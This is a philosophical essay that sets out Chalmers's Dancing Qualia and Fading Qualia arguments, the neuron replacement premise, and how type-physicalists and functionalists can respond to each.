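# Type-physicalism and the neuron replacement premise in the Dancing Qualia argument

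## Two views of what an experience is: a physical type or a causal role

Most philosophers who work on conscious experience accept that what a person experiences depends on what goes on in that person's brain, but they disagree about which features of the brain matter. Some think its material matters, including the cells, the chemistry and the particular kinds of activity that neurons carry out. Others think what matters is how the parts of the brain act on one another, a pattern that quite different material might share.

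In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) used a thought experiment to defend the importance of the brain's causal pattern to experience. A person's head contains a switch that determines whether a group of neurons or a silicon circuit does the same work. If the material mattered to experience, flipping the switch could turn the person's experience of red into an experience of blue, but the person would notice nothing because the brain would otherwise run exactly as before. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded that the material does not matter in itself. Type-physicalists, who hold that each kind of experience is a kind of physical state, can object that he assumes what they dispute, namely that everything relevant to experience survives the change of material. Whether this objection is fair depends on what each side takes an experience to be.

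A person who looks at a ripe tomato can tell it from a lettuce, call it red and reach for it. An observer could in principle trace all of this through the eye, the brain and the muscles. But the tomato also looks a certain way to the person. There is something it is like to see red, smell coffee or have a headache. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. Some writers reserve the word for qualities that are non-physical by definition, but in the Dancing Qualia argument it means the felt qualities of experience, whether or not they turn out to be physical.

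"An experience" can mean a kind of experience or a single occurrence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* illustrates the difference with a telegram that reads "love and love and love", which contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. Likewise, toothache is a type, and the toothache that someone has this afternoon is a token of it. Token physicalism holds that every token experience is a physical event. Most parties to the dispute can accept this modest view, and a philosopher can hold it while denying that all toothaches have anything physical in common.

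### Type-physicalism

Type-physicalism, or the identity theory, is a much stronger claim. Moti Mizrahi, in *One's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, uses Daniel Stoljar's formulation: for every mental property F that anything actually has, there is some physical property G such that F = G. In the usual example, F is being in pain and G is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a class of nerve fibres, which philosophers use as a placeholder for whatever neural kind science eventually finds. If pain and C-fibre firing are the same property, then anything in pain must have C-fibre firing, and anything with C-fibre firing must be in pain. The claim is modelled on the identity of water and H2O. As Thomas Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability*, everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water.

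In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place argued that consciousness could be a brain process even if the two terms differ in meaning. This answers the objection that "pain" does not mean "C-fibre firing", since people complained of pain long before anyone had heard of nerve fibres. Some identities are true by definition, such as that a square is an equilateral rectangle, but others have to be discovered. Someone might find out, for example, that a certain table is an old packing case and nothing more. Place put "consciousness is a process in the brain" in the second group, along with "lightning is a motion of electric charges". Both are scientific hypotheses, so they can't be established or ruled out just by thinking about what the words mean.

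Place proposed that we accept an identity when the scientific account directly explains the observations that people make without any science. An electric discharge through the air produces the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash, so we say that the flash is the discharge. Correlation alone is not enough, since the tides follow the phases of the moon but are not identical to them. For consciousness, brain science would have to explain why people describe their experiences as they do. This test does not obviously favour neurons over other materials, because if a silicon brain produced the same descriptions, processes in the silicon would explain them.

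J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, insisted even more firmly on the difference between identity and correlation. "You cannot correlate something with itself," he wrote; we can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself. If sensations merely accompanied brain processes, they would be something extra, and there would have to be extra laws connecting a simple sensation with an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, unlike any basic law that science has found. If sensations are brain processes, no such laws are needed. This is an appeal to simplicity. Smart did not think an experiment could decide between his theory and a dualism in which sensations accompany brain processes without affecting them, because both fit the same observations.

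Smart was less sure of his answer to an objection he credited to Max Black. Even if having a yellowish-orange after-image is a brain process, that process still seems to have a felt yellowness that no description of neurons mentions, so perhaps the dualist can give up the separate process but keep a separate property. Smart replied that a report of an after-image is neutral about what sort of thing it reports. The speaker is saying roughly that something is going on like what goes on when an orange is really there in good light, and a brain process could fit that description. Chalmers later objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that if "something is going on" covers any process at all, it is too broad to capture experience, and if it covers only experiences, it no longer shows that they are physical. The dispute remains unsettled, and much of the resistance to type-physicalism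 still comes from the sense that a neural description leaves out the felt quality.

The theory has changed in one important respect since the 1950s. Place and Smart thought that the identities they proposed between experiences and brain processes were contingent, meaning true but possibly false had things been different, because they assumed that a necessary truth must be knowable without investigation. In the early 1970s Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths can be discovered only by investigation. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Later defenders of the identity theory, including Christopher Hill, Brian McLaughlin and Polger, hold that the identity of experiences with brain processes is also necessary and can be discovered only by investigation. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Polger accepts that a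 single possible case of pain without the relevant brain process, however remote, would refute the theory.

Kripke thought that pain without C-fibre firing was possible, because we seem able to imagine it and he saw no way to explain that appearance away. When we seem to imagine water that is not H2O, he argued, we are imagining some other stuff that looks like water. He thought the same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Polger replies that someone who already accepts that pain is C-fibre firing has no reason to grant that the imagined case is possible.

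### Functionalism

An engineer who sees a box labelled "amplifier" on the plan of a radio knows that the part takes in a weak signal and puts out a stronger one, but not whether it is a glass valve or a transistor. Being an amplifier is a causal role, a pattern of causes and effects. The valve or transistor is the realiser, the physical thing that plays the role.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Pain is typically caused by damage to the body, and it typically causes the belief that something is wrong, a wish for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. For a functionalist, any creature with an internal state that plays this role is in pain, whatever the state consists of. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, proposed this view as a direct rival to the identity theory. He argued that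 pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a physical-chemical state of the brain.

A type-physicalist can agree with a functionalist that in human beings some kind of neural activity plays the pain role. For the functionalist, being in pain is having some state that plays that role, just as having an amplifier is having some part that amplifies. For the type-physicalist, pain is the neural state itself, and the role is what that state happens to do, or at most how we pick it out. The two views imply the same answer about who is in pain among human beings with ordinary brains. They diverge when silicon replaces the neurons, because something still plays the role but the familiar neural state is gone.

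Putnam's main argument against the identity theory relied on the variety of creatures that feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel it, and their brains differ greatly. If pain is one physical kind, then all of them must be in a state of that kind whenever they feel pain, and so must any other creature that could feel pain under the laws of nature, including any life on other planets. Putnam thought this very unlikely. He added that the identity theory covers every mental state, so a single state that humans and octopuses share but realise differently would be enough to refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises: some mental kinds can have several distinct physical realisers, and a kind that can have several distinct realisers is not identical with any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds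 are not identical with any one of their physical realisers. Within about ten years most philosophers regarded the identity theory as a dead end, and Polger names this argument as the main reason.

The premise about several realisers has since been challenged. Establishing it from actual animals requires showing both that a human being and an octopus feel the same kind of pain and that their brain states differ in kind, and Polger finds the evidence for both weak. The difference between two brains may be variation within one broader neural kind. A well-known experiment on ferrets shows how hard it is to find a clear case. Researchers redirected the ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This suggested that one capacity had two realisers, but sceptics point out that the ferrets saw much worse than normal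 ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Polger still describes the case against reduction as the mainstream position, while Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, judges that "the jury is still out".

Philosophers often include silicon androids among the possible bearers of pain, but a type-physicalist may doubt that a silicon system could feel anything, so the example doesn't count against type-physicalism without a further argument. Chalmers tries to supply that argument with the switch in his Dancing Qualia thought experiment.

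### Two versions of type-physicalism

Type-physicalists have answered Putnam in more than one way, and their answers affect what they should say about the switch. Polger and Hill identify an experience with a neural kind wherever it occurs. If octopuses lack the neural kind that is human pain, they do not have that kind of pain, though they may have some other unpleasant state. Unless the neural kind is defined broadly enough to include silicon, replacing the relevant neurons with a silicon circuit removes both the kind and the experience, however well the circuit does the neurons' job.

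David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong used causal roles to argue that experiences are physical states. In a 1966 argument quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis says that typical causes and effects define each sort of experience. Physical states turn out to have those causes and effects, so he concludes that those states are the experiences. He starts from the role, as functionalists do, but applies the word "pain" to the physical state that fills it.

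This gave him a quick reply to Putnam. It sounds contradictory to say that there is only one winning lottery number, that it is 03, and that it is 61, but the contradiction disappears if 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain can be C-fibre firing in human beings and something else in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim developed the idea into identities that hold only for a given type of physical structure, probably one narrower than a species. But this makes the link between pain and C-fibre firing contingent, because if another state had filled the role in human beings, "pain" would have named that state. Polger does not count this as a strict identity theory for that reason.

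On the Lewis and Armstrong version, "pain" names whatever fills the pain role in the relevant population, so whether the silicon state is pain depends on which population is relevant for a person with a silicon circuit. To choose a population, Lewis considered whether it is our own, whether the individual belongs to it and is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind, such as a species. A person with one silicon circuit belongs to the human species but is very atypical of it. If humans are the right comparison, the silicon state is not pain, because neurons fill the role in humans. In a species whose members all had such circuits, the same silicon state would be pain. This may be tolerable as an account of how we use the word, but it is harder to accept as an account of what someone feels when the switch flips, since the choice of comparison class should not determine what they feel.

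### Laws of nature and Chalmers's position

The dispute also depends on what "possible" means. A situation is logically possible if it can be described without contradiction, and nomologically possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature. A spacecraft that accelerates past the speed of light is logically possible but nomologically impossible. Many philosophers place metaphysical possibility between the two, and it covers what could really have been the case. On Kripke's view, water without hydrogen is metaphysically impossible, even though someone ignorant of chemistry could describe it without contradiction.

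Chalmers's claim is only about nomological possibility. He distinguishes two questions about the laws that connect physical processes with experience. The first is how strong the connection is, that is, whether experience is nothing over and above the physical process or is tied to it by a contingent law, like the law of gravity. The second is which physical properties the laws involve. He argues that they involve functional organisation, the pattern of dependence among a system's parts, whatever those parts are. His thesis, the principle of organisational invariance, is that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious one, and in the corresponding state, has experiences that feel exactly the same. He grants that one can coherently describe a system with the right organisation and no experience, but argues that this no more counts against a law of nature than the intelligibility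 of a world without relativity counts against Einstein's theory.

Chalmers is not a functionalist of Putnam's sort. He thinks arguments that organisation without experience is logically or metaphysically possible have a good chance of success, and if they succeed, having an experience cannot simply be having a certain organisation. He calls his own view nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organisation is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, whether or not experience is anything more than organisation. This is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with some forms of property dualism, on which experiences are non-physical properties that the laws of nature attach to physical systems. Chalmers developed a theory of non-physical qualia in his 1996 book, but the Dancing Qualia argument does not depend on it. The dispute over the switch also does not divide physicalists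 from dualists, since a dualist could hold that the laws attach experience to neural chemistry and so agree with the type-physicalist about silicon.

A claim about natural law is still strong enough to threaten type-physicalism. Suppose that pain is identical with a neural kind N, and that the laws of nature allow a silicon system that lacks N but has the same organisation as a human in pain. The principle of organisational invariance implies that this system is in pain, so pain can occur without N and is not identical with it. A type-physicalist can accept that this argument is valid but reject the principle. On their view, pain is N and the silicon system lacks N, so the system is not in pain and the principle is false. Logic alone does not favour either argument. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to accept the principle that does not already assume the identity is false, and he looks for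 it in what would happen to a person while the switch goes back and forth.

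## The Dancing Qualia argument step by step

Chalmers starts with an ordinary person and changes that person's brain a little at a time. He does this because arguments about whether a silicon system could have experiences often rely on strange examples that change neither side's mind. Ned Block imagined the people of China interacting as the neurons of a brain do, and found it bizarre that the crowd as a whole should have a mind. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes. Chalmers replied that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, even though that is just as strange.

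Chalmers wants to support the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences that feel exactly the same. A functional isomorph has the same functional organisation and is in the corresponding state. The second condition rules out, for example, the sleeping twin of someone who is awake. How we describe a brain's functional organisation depends on how finely we divide the brain into parts and states. Describing it as two interacting hemispheres would leave out nearly everything that explains what a person does. Chalmers requires a description fine-grained enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he assumes for illustration that the level of single neurons will do.

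The principle is a conditional claim about what a functional isomorph of a human brain would experience if it could exist without neurons and similar cells. Andreas Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could therefore be true even if the laws of nature allow no such isomorph.

### The premises

Chalmers argues by reductio. He supposes that the principle is false and tries to show that this leads to something very hard to believe.

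1. Two functional isomorphs can differ in experience. For example, a person looking at an apple has a red experience, while a silicon isomorph of that person, looking at the same apple, has a blue one.
2. A series of small replacements joins the two systems, and every system in the series has the same functional organisation. This is the replacement premise.
3. Somewhere in the series, two systems differ in at most a tenth of their parts and yet differ noticeably in experience.
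4. If we install the second system's circuit in the first as a backup, flipping a switch between the two circuits changes a single subject's experience.
5. The functional organisation stays the same when the switch flips, so the subject forms no new judgement.
6. A rational subject who is paying attention can notice a change in experience as large as this one. This is the noticing premise.

Premises 1 to 5 together describe a rational, attentive person whose experience changes noticeably but who has no way of noticing the change. Premise 6 rules out such a person, so at least one of the six premises is false, and Chalmers thinks premise 1 is by far the best candidate.

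A type-physicalist who thinks the laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph that lacks the relevant neural kind has to accept premise 1 and reject one of the others.

### From neurons to silicon

"Red experience" here means the kind of experience the person usually has when looking at red things. An isomorph with inverted qualia would still call the apple red, sort it with tomatoes and stop at red traffic lights. Only its experience would differ. The type-physicalist has no particular reason to predict a blue experience. If silicon lacks the relevant neural kind, it is more natural to predict that the colour experience is missing, unless some physical kind in the silicon is an experience of a different sort. Chalmers uses red and blue because they are easy to picture, and he holds that the argument works equally well against absent qualia.

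First, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers turn the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes a response, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. As long as the chip gives the right output for every input, the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips no longer need chemistry to communicate, so an ordinary digital connection can join them. As the silicon region grows, biochemical processes remain only at its edge. By the end of the series, no neurons are left, and the silicon system controls the same body through transducers and effectors, which carry signals in and out. If other brain cells, such as glia, also contribute to the processing, they count as components and are replaced too.

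In premise 2, Chalmers assumes only that the replacements preserve the organisation. He can't assume an answer to the question at issue, which is whether they also preserve experience. Critics question whether a chip could do everything a neuron does, and whether the organisation includes everything relevant to experience.

### How large a jump ten replacements must contain

To support premise 3, Chalmers divides the series between the person and the silicon isomorph into ten large steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain with silicon. He argues that red and blue experiences are too different for ten changes, each too small to notice, to lead from one to the other.

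Suppose, for illustration, that red and blue are 50 steps apart, where one step is the smallest difference in colour experience that a person can notice. The ten changes must then add up to at least 50 steps. If every change were smaller than 5 steps, the total would be less than 50. So at least one change must be 5 steps or more, which is well above the one step that a person can notice. This holds whether the experience shifts evenly, jumps all at once or goes by way of green, since a detour only adds to the total.

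Now suppose that the person and the isomorph have experiences only 8 steps apart. Ten changes of 0.8 of a step each would cover the distance, and each would be too small to notice. So if we installed a switch at any point in the series, the subject would unsurprisingly report no change. Chalmers admits that the argument does not exclude such mild inversions. In his example, there may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each too close to the next for anyone to tell them apart.

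Larger replacements would help, because fewer would be needed to cover the same distance. The table continues the invented example. If a figure is below 1, every change in the series could go unnoticed.

| Share of the brain replaced each time | Number of replacements | Largest change must be at least (50 steps apart) | Largest change must be at least (8 steps apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 steps | 0.8 of a step |
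| 20% | 5 | 10 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 25% | 4 | 12.5 steps | 2 steps |
| 50% | 2 | 25 steps | 4 steps |

But we can't keep increasing the share. If the switch exchanged half of the brain, someone could reasonably say that flipping it creates a new person, and it wouldn't be odd for a new person to notice no change. Chalmers thinks we might go as high as 20 or 25 per cent before personal identity becomes a problem. That would still allow very mild inversions, since four or five unnoticeable changes could add up to one.

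Chalmers's better answer is that experience is unlikely to depend equally on every part of the brain. If colour experience depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, a single replacement of that area could produce the whole inversion. The difference of 8 steps would then come in one jump, and the subject ought to notice it. Chalmers says that any mild inversion that remains possible would matter little, and that it would be strange for the laws of nature to allow small inversions but forbid large ones.

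The location of colour experience also affects how striking the case is. In the worked example, only a change of 5 steps is certain, which might take the subject from one red to a rather different red, while in Chalmers's story the apple goes from red to blue. He says this difference does not affect the argument, and strictly he is right, since premise 3 requires only a noticeable change. Still, it is easier to believe that someone could miss a shift of 5 steps than a shift of 50, so the noticing premise is most convincing when a small circuit is responsible for the whole difference. A type-physicalist who identifies colour experience with activity in one small visual area can hardly object to that version, because replacing the area removes all of the relevant neural kind at once.

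No colour test could tell two isomorphs apart, because both sort colours in exactly the same way. When Chalmers calls the difference between their experiences "noticeable", he means that it is large enough for one person to notice if that person had both experiences. The switch is meant to give one person both.

### The switch

Chalmers casts himself as the subject and calls the second system Bill. Bill is just like Chalmers, except that he has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has neurons in some small region of his brain. By premises 1 to 3, Chalmers has a red experience and Bill has a noticeably different one, say blue.

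Surgeons now install a silicon circuit like Bill's in Chalmers's head, next to the neurons that do the same job. At first, the circuit's inputs may be connected, so that its state keeps pace with that of the neurons, but its outputs are not. Chalmers presumably still has a red experience at this stage, since the circuit plays no part in his processing and he "might as well have eaten it". Flipping the switch pushes the neurons' connections out of the way and connects the circuit's outputs instead.

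Chalmers is now physically just like Bill, except for some disconnected neurons. If those seem to matter, we can imagine that flipping the switch destroys them. Bill has a blue experience, so Chalmers must have one too. A type-physicalist has no reason to object, because two systems in the same physical state, apart from an idle circuit, should have the same kinds of experience. Flipping the switch back restores the red experience, and flipping it repeatedly makes red and blue alternate, or "dance", before his eyes.

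Premise 4 also requires that a single subject has both experiences. In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) object that Chalmers never shows this. They add that experience may differ before and after the flip without anyone experiencing the change.

Premise 5 follows because the two circuits match. The silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the neurons would have sent, so everything after the flip continues as it would have without it. Chalmers does not jump, exclaim or become distracted, and has no tendency to say that something strange is going on. If a judgement is a functional state, then he makes no new judgement either. Some philosophers reject that account of judgement, but Chalmers thinks even they should doubt that such a replacement could add the thought "My qualia just flipped". Something in the brain would have to correspond to the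 thought. The neurons outside the circuit behave as they would have anyway, and it would be odd if the small silicon circuit were having the thought on its own.

This is why Chalmers needs a switch and not just a person with inverted qualia. Someone whose colours have always been inverted relative to other people's need not be mistaken about anything. As van Heuveln and colleagues explain, such a person may be unable to characterise a single colour experience, but should be able to tell when one changes to another. They trace premise 6 to Chalmers's more general assumption that conscious experience and cognition correspond, which they call the coherence principle. They also list his rejection of materialism among the background assumptions, but none of the six premises depends on it.

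Chalmers gives a further reason to accept the noticing premise. Molecules in the brain constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same work. There was selection pressure to keep that work reliable, but none to preserve physical properties that don't affect it. If experience depended on those properties, our qualia might be dancing all the time. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this possibility because we believe we would notice, and we can't keep using that reply if we abandon the noticing premise to deal with the switch.

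Chalmers sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience when small changes within neurons do not. A type-physicalist who identifies an experience with a neural kind can reply that ordinary molecular changes preserve that kind, while replacement with a silicon circuit does not. This would explain why colours stay the same in ordinary life without appealing to what the subject notices, but not how the subject could miss the change when the switch flips.

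Chalmers imagines doing the experiment himself. He expects that he would report a constant red and become more convinced than ever that organisation determines experience. He grants that this would not be proof but says that the evidence would be hard to dispute. This seems to overstate what the experiment could show. By premise 5, the subject would say the same thing whether the experience changed or not, so the report can't be evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Chalmers's conclusion rests instead on the noticing premise, which we have to judge before anyone runs the experiment.

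### Differences that the switch cannot test

Besides mild inversions, Chalmers allows a few exceptions, one of which involves speed. If an isomorph runs much faster or slower than the person, a circuit from one system will not work properly in the other. We could adjust the isomorph to the person's speed and do the experiment on that version, so the only possibility left is that a change of speed alone inverts experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to have this effect when nothing else does.

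The argument does not apply to differences in experience that depend only on a person's history, because flipping a switch can't change that history. For example, suppose that someone born in the southern hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the north sees red, although their brains are now exactly alike. Chalmers accepts that the past affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, but he sees little reason to believe that it affects present experience directly, without leaving any physical trace.

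The argument also does not apply to experiences that the subject is not attending to. The premise that the subject would notice a change covers only attentive subjects, so colours at the edge of the visual field might change unnoticed. But then organisation would determine the colours that a person attends to, and something else would determine the rest. Chalmers asks whether a red at the edge that has been inverted to green is supposed to turn back to red when the person looks at it. He finds a theory with this consequence very unsatisfying.

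These exceptions do little to help type-physicalists, who expect a difference in physical kind to matter at normal speed, whatever the person's history, and in the middle of the visual field as much as at the edge. To keep premise 1 in the form type-physicalism requires, they have to reject another premise outright.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers's companion argument, the Fading Qualia argument, uses the same replacements but no switch, and it is aimed at absent qualia. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, puts it in two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are possible under the laws of nature, then fading qualia are possible too. The second is that fading qualia are not possible. It follows that absent qualia are not possible either.

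Imagine a person at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. This person is at one end of a series, and Robot, a silicon isomorph with no experience, is at the other. Experience must disappear somewhere between the two, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron could eliminate a whole field of vivid experience. We could then divide that replacement into smaller ones, until exchanging a few molecules was enough to eliminate it. Chalmers objects that this would require a sharp break in the laws of nature, unlike any we know and at an arbitrary point. He considers the reply that in some physical systems a tiny cause has a large effect. In those systems, however, the effect still passes through intermediate values as the cause varies, so the comparison implies that experience would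 fade gradually.

He adds that if experience could disappear suddenly, switching one neuron back and forth would make it blink in and out. Mogensen is less sure that this is absurd. Some researchers think that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them, and we would not expect anyone to notice the gaps, since they contain no experience. The Dancing Qualia argument avoids this difficulty because the subject is conscious both before and after the flip.

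Suppose instead that experience fades gradually. Chalmers calls a system halfway along the series Joe. Where the original person sees bright red, Joe sees pale pink, and many shades that the person experiences as different look the same to him. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original person, so he praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise and the headache. He is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks such a being is very unlikely to be possible under the actual laws of nature.

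People do lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but their thinking and behaviour change as well. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers says the processes that form their beliefs are damaged, and we have no such explanation for Joe, who reasons as well as anyone.

Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. This patient would have true beliefs about his experience but be unable to express them. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support those beliefs. Joe's remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the silicon was producing the panic. Searle's outcome would therefore require the patient's beliefs to change without any corresponding change in how the system functions.

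The Fading Qualia argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If experience shifted from red towards blue along the series, the systems in between might have colour experiences as vivid and distinct as the original person's, so their reports of bright colours or of a difference between two shades could be correct. Chalmers therefore needs the switch to show that isomorphs have the same experiences, not merely some experience.

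Mogensen offers defenders of a biological view a way to avoid both sudden disappearance and fading. If an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, then as silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway along, it may be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, much as it can be indeterminate whether some grains of sand are a heap. He never definitely has a pale experience, so there is no stage at which a conscious Joe is definitely wrong about his experience.

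This reply depends on two assumptions that Mogensen admits are controversial. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases. The other is that the parts of the pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If the part responsible for colour could be conscious by itself, replacing just that part might remove the colours but not the rest of the person's experience. The problem of a conscious subject who is mistaken about their own experience would then return. Type-physicalists who identify colour experience with activity in one small area of the brain therefore can't use Mogensen's reply and have to question whether people judge their own experience as reliably as Chalmers supposes.

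### How strong Chalmers takes the arguments to be

Chalmers offers his thought experiments as a plausibility argument, not a proof of the principle. Proof is rarely available in this area, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being in the world. He grants that dancing qualia may be logically possible, but he thinks we should take them about as seriously as the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, which is also logically possible. A philosopher can accept dancing qualia without contradicting herself, but she has to accept that experience and judgement can diverge much further than most people would have thought. Chalmers wants to show that denying the principle has this consequence.

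In 1995 Chalmers considered Dancing Qualia a stronger argument than Fading Qualia, even against absent qualia. If experience fades over a series of different systems, no single subject has to undergo the change. When the switch flips in Dancing Qualia, a vivid experience instantly becomes dull while the subject is paying full attention. Chalmers thought an opponent would find this far harder to accept than the case of Joe in Fading Qualia.

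Mogensen, citing a note in Chalmers's 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*, reports that Chalmers has since reversed this ranking and now regards Fading Qualia as the stronger argument. Fading Qualia needs fewer assumptions. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing at a single moment, so Chalmers does not have to show that one subject survives the flip or can compare a present experience with an earlier one. But Fading Qualia supports only the claim that isomorphs of conscious systems are conscious. Chalmers still needs Dancing Qualia to reach the full principle that their experiences are exactly alike.

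## What it means to keep causal organisation while changing the material

Both of Chalmers's arguments involve changing a brain's material part by part while keeping its functional organisation the same. Whether this is possible and how much it would prove depend on what counts as part of that organisation.

### Components, states and dependencies

Chalmers defines a functional organisation by the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and a set of dependencies. The dependencies fix how each component's state follows from the previous states of all the components and from inputs, and how the system's outputs follow from those previous states. The definition leaves everything else about the components open, including their size and material. A physical system realises the organisation if we can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states,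 so that the causal relations among the parts match the dependencies exactly.

Take a system with two components, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At each tick of a clock, A comes on if B was off and goes off if B was on, while B copies what A was doing. The system has no inputs, and its only output is a lamp that is lit whenever B is on. This table gives all the dependencies between A and B:

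| A now | B now | A at the next tick | B at the next tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | off |
| on | off | on | on |
| on | on | off | on |
| off | on | off | off |

If both components are off at the start, the system goes through the rows in order and then returns to the first, so the lamp is dark for two ticks and lit for two.

Two nerve cells could realise this table. Suppose a tick lasts ten milliseconds and a cell counts as on if it fires during the tick. Cell A fires by itself unless B has just inhibited it, and B fires only if A has just excited it. Two relays, which are electromagnetic switches, could also realise the table. A relay counts as on while current flows through its coil. Relay A gets its current through a contact that relay B opens when B is on, and relay B gets its current through a contact that A closes when A is on. The cells release chemicals and the relays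 move pieces of metal, but the table is true of both pairs. When both pairs are also on the same row, they are functional isomorphs.

The table fixes what A would do if someone interfered with B, as well as the order in which things happen. A would stay on for as long as we held B off. Two lamps on separate timers could go on and off in the same order as A and B, but they wouldn't realise the table, because holding one lamp off would make no difference to the other.

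We could also describe the two cells more coarsely, as one component with four states that repeat in a fixed order. We could still predict when the lamp is lit, but the description would also be true of a clock hand that lights a lamp for half of each turn. Or we could describe the cells more finely and count their membranes and chemical stores as separate components. Chalmers requires a description fine-grained enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, including in circumstances that never arise.

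This rule sets a minimum level of detail but does not pick out one correct level. Taken literally, it lets us describe the cells as a single component with four states, since that is enough to determine what the lamp will do. The coarser the descriptions we allow, the more systems count as isomorphs and the stronger the principle of organisational invariance becomes. Chalmers mostly avoids the issue by working with neurons. Because the rule sets the minimum by behaviour, a physical difference that could never affect what a system does can fall outside the organisation, regardless of whether anyone thinks it affects experience.

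### What the table leaves out

Suppose potassium ions leak into the fluid around both cells whenever cell A fires, and the cells slowly pump them back. The table omits potassium, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the potassium does.

A high concentration of potassium might make B fire whether or not A has just fired. The two rows in which A is off would then be wrong, because they show B off at the next tick. The cells would soon get stuck with A off and B on, because B would keep inhibiting A and the potassium would keep B firing. While A was silent, the potassium would gradually clear and the cycle would start again. So the cells, unlike the relays, would pause from time to time with the lamp lit.

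In this case the table was incomplete. It should include the concentration as a third component, with enough states to predict the pauses. A matching relay system would need a component with the same role, but that component wouldn't have to use potassium. It could be a capacitor that charged a little each time relay A came on, drained slowly and kept relay B on while it was charged.

Alternatively, the potassium might rise and fall without ever changing when either cell fires. The original table would then be complete, and the relays would match it with nothing that corresponds to potassium. Someone could still believe that potassium affects what a creature with such cells feels, but they would need to support this belief with a view that ties experience to the material, such as a type-physicalism whose neural kinds involve potassium.

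Some cases fall between these two. For example, potassium might change the chemistry inside the cells but not their firing. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on organisation within neurons could include this chemistry in a finer table. But other materials might also realise the finer table, and we could then ask the same question about whatever it leaves out.

An opponent can therefore object in two ways. They can argue that the complete table for a real neuron includes effects that no silicon part could reproduce, which would make the replacement premise false for silicon. Or they can accept that silicon could match the complete table but hold that experience depends on something outside it. This second objection leaves the premise true but denies that keeping the organisation is enough to keep the experience.

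Chalmers replies that if silicon can't match a neuron, silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle, which concerns only functional isomorphs. He says the same about Searle's suggestion that silicon implants might slowly paralyse the patient. But if silicon can match a neuron, his opponent has to rely on a property that makes no difference to anything the subject says or does.

### Three things a replacement could preserve

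When we say that a chip does the same job as a neuron, we might mean that it has the same input-output function, that it preserves the organisation of the whole brain, or that it has all of the neuron's causal powers.

A part's input-output function specifies what it sends out for each input it receives. If we replace every neuron with a chip that has the same input-output function and connections, the brain keeps its organisation at the level of neurons. But a replacement can preserve the input-output function of a larger part without preserving the organisation inside it. For example, we could replace A and B with a single timer that lights the lamp for two ticks in every four. The lamp would behave as before, but the timer would contain no two components that depend on each other as A and B did.

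The organisation can also stay the same even when a single part's input-output function changes. Once Chalmers joins neighbouring chips with digital connections, a chip in the middle of the silicon region could no longer take a neuron's place among neurons, because it cannot receive chemical signals. But its states still depend on those of its neighbours as the neuron's did, so the organisation is preserved.

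Chalmers imagines a silicon circuit whose components match the neurons one by one. But he thinks the subject makes no new judgement after the switch because the circuit sends the right signals to the rest of the brain. A circuit with a very different internal organisation could send the same signals. If the argument works, it seems to show that the internal organisation of a small brain region doesn't matter to experience as long as its outputs are right. This goes further than the principle of organisational invariance, and some people who accept the principle may find it hard to believe.

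A neuron's causal powers include more than its signals. It uses glucose, takes up certain dyes, can catch a virus and dies if deprived of oxygen for too long. A silicon chip does none of this. If a replacement did all of it whenever a neuron would, it is hard to see how its material could be different. On the view that a physical kind is defined by its causal powers, the replacement would be another neuron. So if keeping the causal organisation meant keeping every causal power, nobody could keep it while changing the material, and the switch would only exchange some neurons for others.

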